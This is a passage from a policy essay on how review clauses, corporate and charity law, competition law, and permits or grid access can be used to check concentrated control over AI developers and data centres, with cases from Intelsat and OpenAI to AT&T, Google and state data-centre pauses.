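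Even a successful conference could not have amended the Charter unless all five permanent members ratified the change. Members enlarged the Security Council from 11 seats to 15 in 1965 through the ordinary amendment procedure, but did not change the veto.

Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 did decide on time how long to extend it. The treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, which promise to negotiate towards disarmament, while the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In May 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a vote. The nuclear states accepted a stronger review process and a list of aims that included a ban on nuclear tests. Countries began signing a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never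 entered into force.

Neither option in 1995 would have changed which states the treaty allowed to have nuclear weapons, and changing its terms would have required the consent of all five nuclear states. Letting the treaty lapse was a poor threat because it would also have freed the non-nuclear members' neighbours to build weapons. Many of those members wanted a permanent treaty for that reason, but by agreeing to one, the non-nuclear members gave up their best opportunity to bargain over disarmament.

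In all three cases the holders could refuse new terms and keep the old ones. Intelsat's terms set firmer dates and required a government to call the conference, which made delay more awkward. More importantly, the United States needed things from the other members that it could not secure under the old terms. A review clause gives objectors a time and place to bargain, but they must also have something the holders want.

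### A project to build AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes a project modeled on Intelsat. A group of democratic countries would build artificial general intelligence together and ban the largest training runs outside the project. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would contract one or more companies to do the work.

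Equity would determine votes. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that comply with its rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could invest but not vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

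MacAskill wants to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. His draft treaty is explicitly interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

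The draft treaty leaves out the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree to major decisions, and this omission could undo the limit on American power. Before later members buy any equity, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 allocated voting points, or 67.5%. If a two-thirds vote counts only allocated points, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. If it counts all 100 points, the United States would need every other founder to reach 67%. The founders would have to settle which points count before signing, but restoring the missing requirement would solve most of the problem.

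Timing is a harder problem. American negotiators in 1964 expected their advantage to shrink, but the leader of an AGI project might expect its advantage to grow. Forethought's study of Intelsat acknowledges that the United States would then have less reason to trade away later influence. A deadline five years after AGI could also be very late if AI had greatly accelerated technological progress by then. The draft doesn't settle what happens if the parties miss the deadline. If the interim terms continue, delay favours the United States, as it did in 1969.

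The kill switches are meant to give the smaller founders some leverage at that point. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept them, and mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. Either version lets a country stop the project but not take it over. A country might also threaten a shutdown to demand favours. Dividing the encrypted weights protects stored copies, but running a model normally means decrypting its weights, so the founders would also have to secure the machines that run it.

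Most of the world would have no part in writing the founding terms. MacAskill concedes that this is unjust, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to put any international limit on American control. Critics of centralisation can also object to the ban on outside training, which would leave a country that disliked the project with no lawful way to build a rival. Intelsat's members, by contrast, could eventually turn to regional satellites and cables. MacAskill thinks a temporary monopoly is worth the risk because it would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. He calls his support tentative, and has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal.

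### Will anyone invest?

Investors may refuse to fund something that others can take away. Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 shows that this concern is reasonable. The act let local authorities buy private electricity companies after 21 years for the value of their equipment, with nothing for goodwill or future profits. Companies complained that they could not raise money on those terms, and Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. The effect of the original terms on Britain's slow start in electricity is hard to judge, because a speculative bubble in electric lighting had also just burst.

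A distant end date should matter less to investors than those companies suggested. If an investment earns the same profit every year forever and investors discount future profits at 12% a year, the first 20 years account for about 90% of its present value, the first 10 for 68%, and the first 5 for 43%. Taking a data centre without payment after 20 years would therefore cost its original investors about a tenth of that value, while taking it after five would cost them more than half. Chips have to pay for themselves within a few years, so a revision after ten years should hardly affect the decision to buy the first set.

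Founders can also protect investors' money without protecting their control. Intelsat's interim agreement required any later terms to safeguard members' investments, and when the United States lost votes in 1973, it kept its right to a return on what it had paid in. That is enough for a pension fund, which wants income, but not for a company that invests to decide what the data centre computes. Such a company may demand a higher return or stay out. The public then has to decide whether the company's participation is worth giving it permanent control.

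### Will the revision make things worse?

Allowing revision could also put a good arrangement under worse control. Intelsat had to charge all countries the same rates, so when competition in rich countries forced prices down, poor countries paid less too. After privatisation, those poor countries no longer had a share in running the network and had to rely on obligations that ITSO monitors. The holder may also be strongest at the time of the review and use it to demand more.

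Founders can reduce this risk by limiting what a revision may do, as Article IX did. They can also require more votes for a change that concentrates power than for one that disperses it. Such a rule favours the founders' judgement, and it would be a mistake if the arrangement later turned out to need a stronger centre. But a permanent text doesn't keep power where the founders put it either. A holder whose customers come to depend on it gains power even if the text is never amended.

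Founders who distrust a company that will run a data centre should put end dates on its powers but leave the limits on it in force until someone repeals them. If its right to run the data centre lapses unless members renew it, the company has to win their support. It could escape an expiring safety limit just by preventing members from agreeing to renew it.

### A clause for a compute consortium

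Suppose a company, A, and four governments build a shared data centre that opens in January 2028. A runs it and contributes 55% of the money. The governments, B, C, D and E, contribute 15%, 12%, 10% and 8%. The five parties' agreement could include the following terms.

1. The operator's right to run the data centre ends on 31 December 2032. Members may renew it for up to five years at a time with two-thirds of all votes. They vote one year before it ends.
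2. Votes follow investment, but no member may cast more than 40%. The other members share any excess equally.
3. Members own the data centre jointly. If they do not renew, they choose a successor by simple majority, and the outgoing operator may neither stand nor vote. It spends its last year handing over. It may then keep its investment or sell it to the successor for cost less depreciation.
4. If there is no successor when the term ends, an independent administrator, whom the members chose at the start, runs existing services at cost. The administrator may not allow the training of new models.
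5. Members may shorten future terms or lower the voting cap with two-thirds of all votes. Lengthening terms, raising the cap or changing this clause requires unanimity.

The cap reduces A's vote from 55% to 40% and adds 3.75 points to each government's. B then has 18.75%, C has 15.75%, D has 13.75% and E has 11.75%.

**The members renew.** In December 2031 A asks for another five years. B agrees after A guarantees B's universities a share of the computing power, and C agrees because it is satisfied with the service. The three have 74.5%, so A continues until the end of 2037. Without the cap, A and C would have had 67% and could have renewed without B. B's universities benefit from the clause even though the operator stays the same.

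**The members do not renew.** Suppose instead that C, D and E discover that A has been giving its own developers priority, and vote against renewing its term. A and B have only 58.75%, so the renewal fails. C, D and E then choose a new operator. If A could stand and vote at this stage, it could return to office immediately with B's support.

A has a year to hand over operations to the new operator. The members spent $4 billion on buildings and power equipment, which they depreciate over 20 years, and $6 billion on chips in January 2028, which they depreciate over five. They bought another $6 billion of chips in January 2031. At the end of 2032, the buildings and power equipment are valued at $3 billion, the first chips at zero and the newer chips at $3.6 billion, for a total of $6.6 billion. A can sell its 55% share to the new operator for $3.63 billion or stay on as an investor with no operating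 role.

The two-thirds rule gives B and C a lot of influence, because together they can block renewal even if A has done nothing wrong. They contributed only 27% of the money and might use that influence to demand favours. A simple majority rule would weaken them, but A would then need the support of only one of the four governments to stay.

If the governments can't agree on a successor, the administrator keeps serving hospitals and other existing users, but no member can train a new model there. Delay therefore hurts both A and the governments, whereas the delay in replacing Intelsat's interim terms gave the United States three more years with a majority.

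## Challenging a holder through company, charity and competition law

Few of today's holders have signed a similar clause, so an objector usually has to use laws that legislators wrote with other companies in mind. The main routes differ in who can use them and how much they can change.

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What can change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company law | Shareholders, directors, or anyone the charter empowers | Directors broke their duties, or a vote or appointment was invalid | Particular decisions; who sits on the board | Months for a disputed board seat, often years for other suits |
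| Charity law | Mainly a state attorney general, seldom donors | Assets are leaving their charitable purpose | Terms of a restructuring; directors; return of assets | 10 months for OpenAI's restructuring; 21 months to judgment in Musk's suit |
| Competition law | Competition authorities; rivals or customers who suffered harm | Dominance, and conduct that shuts out rivals | Contracts and conduct, occasionally ownership | About five years to a remedy in recent US cases |
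| Access and switching rules | Regulators and customers | The rule covers the holder, which has not complied | The terms on which others use a service or leave it | Years to legislate, then weeks or months per customer |

### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. Elon Musk, one of its founders, gave it $38 million and left the board in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). To raise money for compute, the non-profit set up a for-profit company in 2019. The non-profit capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and its board kept control of the new company.

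On 17 November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

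The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and its access to compute, and the board could not keep either. Microsoft supplied the compute, had a licence to much of the technology and was offering the staff jobs. Employees were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined that deal. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a legal entity with few staff and little compute.

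The board also made avoidable mistakes. It gave staff almost no explanation and had no permanent successor ready. A better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff, though it would still have depended on Microsoft's data centres.

According to Gioino, Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter compare OpenAI to the ice-cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving that company permanent rights to sell there, and later spun off its whole ice-cream business. Fried and Reiter conclude that, in both cases, the people charged with protecting the company's mission brought about the opposite of what they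 wanted.

Two cases are limited evidence, but Unilever's tactic would also work for an AI developer. If a company's guardians objected to some use of a model, the company could license the weights to another company that the guardians did not oversee. Guardians who can only appoint directors might learn of the licence after it had taken effect.

### What two attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would receive shares and give up control of the business. Most people who disliked the plan had no right to challenge it. Donors usually cannot enforce the purpose of a gift after making it, and neither can the public the charity is meant to benefit. In the United States, state attorneys general do most of this enforcement. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the attorneys general of both states could object.

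After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit) and the sole right to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general also obtained these conditions:

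- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to hold back a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

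The process took ten months, far less than most lawsuits, because the attorneys general could act before the change happened. OpenAI wanted their agreement and had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive part of SoftBank's investment, so delay hurt the company more than the officials.

Fried doubts that the result will restrain anyone. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the 2023 directors were, that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. If the Foundation wanted to dismiss the chief executive, it would still face opposition from the staff, investors and cloud companies that defeated the old board.

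The conditions may not last either. Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify them because its structure was putting off buyers of its shares. OpenAI does not plan to list before 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). The attorneys general of Delaware and California would decide whether to agree. They answer to the voters of their own states, although OpenAI's users live all over the world.

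### Musk sues too late

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024, when he already owned a competing AI company. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a non-profit.

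On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, which put the cut-off dates at August 2021 and August 2022 respectively. *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the court found he knew or should have known about the shift towards profit years before he sued. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

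Musk said he would appeal. A separate appeal by his company xAI concerns trade secrets that it accuses OpenAI of stealing.

Time limits are a serious problem for anyone challenging a change that happens in stages. OpenAI added a capped-profit company in 2019, took a much larger investment from Microsoft in 2023 and restructured in 2025. An objector who sues after the first stage may struggle to prove harm, but waiting for clear evidence may mean missing the deadline. Arrow and Fisher argued that waiting can be worthwhile when it brings better information, but it isn't if the objector loses the right to sue in the meantime. Public officials sometimes have longer; California, for example, generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring an action over charitable assets.

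Musk could afford years of litigation, which few donors could, but because he was also a rival, OpenAI's lawyers could present the case as an attempt to sabotage a competitor. If he had won everything he asked for, the Foundation would have gained assets and OpenAI would have lost its chief executive, but the public would have had no more say than before.

### Anthropic's trust after the share sale

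Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the board in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's designers, calls it "a kind of modest experiment". A large enough majority of shareholders could override the trustees, and the required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful.

Fried considered this override the best feature of the design. He argued that trustees who know investors can remove them will avoid going too far, so investors will rarely need to remove them. But in October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the company's charter contained no such override. It was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

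The same analysis found that the trust had less power in practice than on paper. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who could normally break a tie. Even if the trust's three directors voted together, they could not outvote him and his allies. The trustees could have restored their majority by filling the seat.

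Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. The trust kept its four board seats, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and the founders received their majority of the other votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the founders also use their special share to choose who fills the remaining board seats. Each founder still in the group has one vote on how to use it, so any four of the seven can decide. If they cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With three left, two of them could presumably control half of Anthropic's general votes, even after giving away nearly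 all their other shares.

If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees together can now overrule the trust, the check that Fried admired has moved from investors to the people the trust is supposed to supervise. Founders and employees may care more about the mission than a pension fund does. But in a dispute between the trustees and the chief executive, employees might side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they would have a legal vote as well as the threat to resign.

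The trustees also depend on the company's suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Amazon and Google, which own much of the hardware Anthropic uses, each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. The two companies' special shares carry almost no votes, but a board that wanted to slow down would still have to negotiate with them over the contracts.

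The listing gave ordinary shareholders one right, to sue over how Anthropic balances their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Anthropic must balance these interests because it is a public benefit corporation, as its *Form S-1* (2026) explains. Under Delaware law, only shareholders may sue over that balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the offer price, 2% of Anthropic was worth about $22 billion, while $2 million bought about 24,100 shares, so a modest investment fund can now bring a case that only a very large investor could have brought before.

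A suit challenging the directors' decision would probably lose, because directors meet the standard if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. The people whose interests the directors must consider cannot sue on this ground unless they buy enough shares, so a job applicant rejected by one of Anthropic's models would need a different legal claim.

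### AT&T's patents and its break-up

Competition law is open to more challengers. In the United States, the federal government, the states and private parties who have suffered harm can all sue. A monopoly is lawful if the company won it with a better product, so challengers must show that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals.

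The US government sued AT&T in 1949, seeking to separate it from its equipment maker, Western Electric. AT&T's local telephone companies bought most of their equipment from Western Electric, which left other manufacturers with few customers. The Defense Department, which relied on AT&T for military work, lobbied against a break-up. Under the settlement of January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of most other industries and license nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies without charge.

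*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and Schnitzer, 2020) measured the effect of the free licences by comparing later patents that cited AT&T's with those that cited similar patents from other companies. A 2017 draft of the study estimated that the decree increased such follow-on innovation by 17% in its first five years, mostly among young and small companies. But the study found no effect in AT&T's own industry, telecommunications equipment, where newcomers still could not reach customers.

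For AI, this suggests that forcing a developer to share its technology would help most in markets it does not otherwise control. A hospital-software company could build products on a cheaply licensed model, but a rival developer would also need compute, and might have to rent it from a competitor. Sharing model weights also differs from licensing a patent because it permanently gives away a secret, whereas a patent is already public and the licence only gives permission to use it.

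The government's second suit, which began in 1974, did change who controlled the network. On 1 January 1984 AT&T transferred its local telephone companies, which held roughly three-quarters of its assets, to seven new regional companies. It kept long-distance service, manufacturing and its laboratories. The split was meant to stop the owner of the local lines from giving its own long-distance service better connections than it gave competitors. AT&T agreed partly because the judge had indicated that the evidence was going against it, and partly because it wanted to sell computers, which the 1956 decree had prevented.

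The break-up opened long-distance service to competition, and AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than half by the late 1990s. Local service remained a monopoly in most places, now owned by seven regional companies instead of AT&T. A 1996 law therefore required the regional companies to lease parts of their networks to competitors, including AT&T. In 2004 an appeals court struck down important parts of the leasing rules, and AT&T soon stopped seeking new residential customers. SBC, one of the regional companies, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

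By the end of 2006, the new AT&T included the former parent company and four of the seven original regional companies, while two others had become part of Verizon. The mergers didn't restore the old monopoly, since by then many people could use a mobile phone or a cable company instead. But competitors that had relied on leased lines learned that their right of access depended on rules that could be weakened.

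### Google loses in court and keeps its search engine

In August 2024 federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and set the final terms of his order that December. Google may not sign exclusive distribution deals for its search engine, Chrome or its AI app Gemini. It must also share some search data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results. It may still pay to be the default, as long as the deal is not exclusive.

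Mehta's reasons help explain how a court can condemn a monopoly and still leave it with its owner. Google had broken the law through its distribution contracts, not by owning Chrome, so selling Chrome would not have addressed the offence directly. In 2001, an appeals court threw out an order to break up Microsoft and asked for clearer evidence that the company's unlawful conduct had caused its market power before a judge imposed such a drastic remedy. That evidence is hard to provide when the company also had a good product, because the judge must estimate how much of its position it would have won anyway.

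He also considered who else a remedy might hurt. Phone makers and small browser companies depended on Google's payments, and banning those payments could have cost them more than it cost Google. He also thought AI chatbots had created competitors with far more money than earlier search companies had. A court in a search case has to ask whether search is becoming more competitive, not who should control AI. This is why AI could help Google keep Chrome, even if that seems odd to someone who fears concentrated control over AI.

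Neither side accepts the result. The states that joined the suit told the appeals court that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, 2026). Google wants the court to throw out the monopoly finding itself. It argues that competition on the merits never breaks the law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The court will hear the appeal in January 2027, more than six years after the suit began.

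Competitors have also had to wait for the data and search results they won. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that Judge Mehta complained at a hearing on 30 October that preparations for sharing them were dragging on. Google has accused the government of demanding measures that go beyond the order. The case took 59 months to reach a remedy, and at 72 months the judge was still waiting for that remedy to work.

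The same appeals court will hear the government's case against Meta in January, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission sued in 2020 over Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025 because the judge found it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, since TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users.

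AI developers could use the same defence. It is hard to prove that any company has a monopoly in models when the leading model changes every few weeks. A monopoly in chips would be easier to prove because Nvidia has a large and lasting share of the market, but a challenger would still have to identify unlawful conduct. The law also has no easy way to treat five competing cloud companies as a single holder unless they have colluded.

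Competition authorities can also review a merger or partnership before it becomes entrenched, but only if it changes who controls a business. After Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined whether Microsoft had gained control of the company. In March 2025, about 15 months later, it decided that Microsoft had material influence but not control, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger. Influence strong enough to help reverse a board's decision may therefore fall outside merger law.

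### Rules that make it easier to leave

Some laws weaken a holder without requiring proof that it did wrong. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch providers and take their data. A provider may require at most two months' notice, and then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027 it may not charge for the switch.

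Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched provider each year, and recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft needed special rules. Fees for moving data are only part of the reason so few switch. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer's recourse against a vendor shrinks as switching costs rise. A switching cost of 9 leaves the customer with a tenth of its full recourse. If abolishing fees lowered that cost to 8, the share would rise only to a ninth. To raise it to a half, the law would also have to remove most of the work of rebuilding software and retraining staff.

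The Data Act reduces some of that work by requiring many cloud services to offer open interfaces and common data formats. But it lets providers keep their trade secrets and intellectual property. A hospital that has further trained a company's model on its own records could take the records, but probably not the modified weights. A provider may also charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so leaving may be very expensive for a customer that has promised to buy computing power for ten years.

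The EU's Digital Markets Act puts heavier duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses need to reach customers. Gatekeepers must let users move their data and, in some cases, give competitors access to their systems. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should have these duties, even though neither met the law's usual numerical tests. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses, and whether chatbot companies qualify for access to Google's search data.

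Authorities can act much faster when they only have to preserve existing access. In October 2025, Meta announced that WhatsApp would exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots from January. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. To issue the order, it only had to show that Meta had probably broken the law and that competitors would suffer serious harm before a final decision. The order left WhatsApp and Meta's own chatbot under Meta's control, but it protected competitors while they still had users.

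The right to switch cloud providers is most useful when another provider has spare capacity. If every large cloud company has sold its capacity years ahead, a hospital with that right may still have to stay with its current provider until someone builds another data centre, which requires land, electricity and a permit.

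## Using land, electricity and permits as leverage

Anyone who builds a data centre needs permission from public authorities. A town decides whether the building fits its zoning plan, and a state can withhold an environmental permit or delay a grid connection. National governments decide which foreign companies may own a site and which chips may cross the border. Unlike a challenger in court, these authorities don't have to show that a company has a monopoly or broke a promise. But their powers apply to the site, and an objector may care mainly about the model that runs there.

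### The obsolescing bargain

Companies that invest abroad often start with a bargaining advantage over the host government and lose it once they build. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mine or oilfield exists, the company can choose between countries and may find nothing, so the host has to offer generous terms. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, the risk has passed, and the terms look too generous. By then the host's own officials have also learned how the business works.

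Suppose a company wants to build one data centre. It would spend $4 billion on the building and grid connection and $6 billion on chips, and earn $12 billion after running costs over the life of the chips. The next-best site would cost the same but earn $11.5 billion. The most the host can demand depends on what the company would lose by leaving.

| Stage | Most the host can demand | What leaving would cost the company |
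|---|---|---|
| Before building | $0.5 billion | The better site's extra earnings |
| After building, if nothing can move | $10.5 billion | Those earnings and a whole new data centre |
| After building, if the chips can move for $1 billion | $5.5 billion | Those earnings, a new building and the move |
| When the chips need replacing | $4.5 billion | Those earnings and a new building |

A demand above $2 billion would leave the company worse off than if it had never built. A company that expects such a demand will stay away or insist on protection first.

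Oil companies went through this process over about 25 years. In the 1930s and 1940s they held decades-long concessions in the Middle East and paid host governments a modest royalty. Venezuela won an equal share of profits in the 1940s, and Saudi Arabia got the same from Aramco, its American-owned producer, in December 1950. Aramco could credit the new Saudi tax against its American tax, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost.

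Iran went further in 1951 and nationalised its British-owned oil industry. The big oil companies refused to handle Iranian oil and pumped more elsewhere. Iran's output fell from over 600,000 barrels a day to about 20,000. A coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister in 1953, and foreign companies returned the following year.

By 1970 buyers had fewer alternatives. Libya pressured Occidental, an American company that got nearly all its foreign oil there, by ordering it to cut production. Occidental agreed to a higher price and more tax, and the other companies in Libya soon followed. Oil-exporting countries then began to bargain together. Iraq nationalised its main foreign producer in 1972 and Venezuela took over its industry in 1976, while Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages between 1973 and 1980. These governments could then decide how much oil to produce and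 what price to charge.

Iran's oilfields were as immovable as Libya's, but the companies could do without Iranian oil in 1951, whereas Occidental needed Libyan oil in 1970.

### What a host can hold on to

Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's guide for investors, applies Vernon's reasoning to AI. A company can move staff or software, but it can't move a campus that depends on one grid connection and one set of permits, so the host gains leverage once the money is spent. This is right about the building, but the oil comparison fits the rest of a data centre less well.

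An oil well can produce for decades after a company drills it, but a data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. The company can refuse to install them if the host changes the terms. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that bargains in manufacturing did not generally become obsolete as they did in mining and oil, and that changing technology helped investors keep their position. AI seems closer to manufacturing than to mining or oil in this respect.

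The example above also ignores how long it takes to relocate. If another site takes two years to build, chips removed from the first one will lose much of their value in storage, which strengthens the host's bargaining position. A company with spare data center capacity in several countries can move its work much faster. It can also copy a model's weights abroad before a dispute becomes serious, so a government that seizes the building may get only the hardware.

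A host government has even less leverage over a tenant than over the site's owner. After an initial period, Anthropic and Google can each leave SpaceX's sites in Memphis with 90 days' notice, so the city may not be able to influence them by pressuring SpaceX.

Suppliers also have leverage, because a government that takes over a data centre still needs replacement chips, spare parts and software updates, mostly from American companies that must obey American export rules. Microsoft has promised to go to court if anyone orders it to suspend its European cloud services, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. That may reassure European governments, but they would still depend on Microsoft winning in court.

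The company can even have leverage over the host. If the host's public services depend on a data centre, the host may lose more from a closure than the company would. Oil-exporting countries usually faced a similar problem with lost revenue, but they still had the oil after the company left.

### The price of changing terms

Foreign investors can sometimes win compensation when a government reverses a decision. More than 2,600 investment treaties and similar agreements are in force, and most let an investor from one member country bring a claim against another member country before an international tribunal. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains how such claims work, but it sells legal services for them and so has an interest in making the risk look serious.

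The investor must first show that it has the right nationality and owns something the treaty protects, such as shares, a loan or a permit. It then argues that the host took the investment without proper compensation or treated it unfairly, for instance by breaking a specific promise the investor had relied on. The host can answer that it was regulating in good faith for a public purpose. If the investor wins, the tribunal usually awards money and leaves the new law in place. If the host refuses to pay, the investor can ask courts in other countries to seize the host's commercial property there.

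Most governments pay the damages awarded against them. The World Bank's arbitration centre found that about 90% of its damages awards with a known outcome ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. Spain is the best-known exception. It cut the prices it had guaranteed to renewable energy producers, faced more than 50 claims, and had 15 unpaid awards by 2023.

Tribunals in the Spanish cases were more sympathetic to investors who had received individual assurances than to those who had relied on a general law. A wind-power dispute in Canada is closer to a data-centre moratorium. Ontario froze offshore wind projects even though Windstream already had a contract to supply power. In 2016 a tribunal ordered Canada to pay 25.2 million Canadian dollars because Ontario had done little to settle the scientific doubts it cited for the freeze and had left the status of Windstream's project unresolved.

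A government is in a fairly strong legal position if it pauses all new data centres for a fixed time while it studies them, but in a weak one if it cancels a single company's permit after promising to honour it. This is a problem for objectors, who often object to one particular permit holder. Founders can reduce the problem by writing review dates and a buy-out price into the original permit, so that the investor can't later claim it expected the terms to last forever.

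If the host in the earlier example demands $4.5 billion when the chips need replacing, and has a 40% chance of having to pay it back, the demand is worth $2.7 billion to the host on average, before interest and legal fees. Large claims can also produce large settlements. The Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall sought €4.3 billion after Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power, and Germany agreed in 2021 to pay it €1.425 billion.

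These treaties protect foreigners, so an American company can't use one against its own state. It would have to rely on American law, which often protects projects that already have their approvals. A foreign owner in Texas might have a treaty claim, but it would be against the United States, even if Texas caused the loss.

### New York and Texas

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, used her existing authority over state agencies to order the first statewide pause on large new data centres on 14 July 2026. The order stops the state's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more (Foley & Lardner, *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting*, 2026). It applies only to applications that were still incomplete, according to MeriTalk SLG's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year*. The order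 exempts sites used mainly for medicine, education, research or manufacturing, and does not affect local permits.

Hochul expects the pause to last about a year. Regulators have 12 months to finish an impact study, but the law firm Anderson Kill points out that the pause ends when the regulators issue their findings, whenever that is.

State legislators had already passed a stricter bill on 4 June. It would pause permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill by 23 November and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). A trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI prefers her version.

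Nobody has lost control of a model or an existing data centre because of the order. New York hasn't yet obtained any payment through it, and companies that don't want to wait can apply in another state. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that in September Hochul announced safety and incident-reporting requirements for data-centre developers and operators. These may bring her closer to controlling what companies do, but a requirement to report an incident is much weaker than a requirement to stop.

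Texas matters more because about a quarter of the planned American AI build-out is there, according to figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted new data-centre connections to the state's grid and ordered an audit, which officials expected to finish by the end of the year. He later added a temporary ban on air permits. None of this amounted to a formal moratorium, according to CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race*, and Abbott's critics complained that projects were still getting permits.

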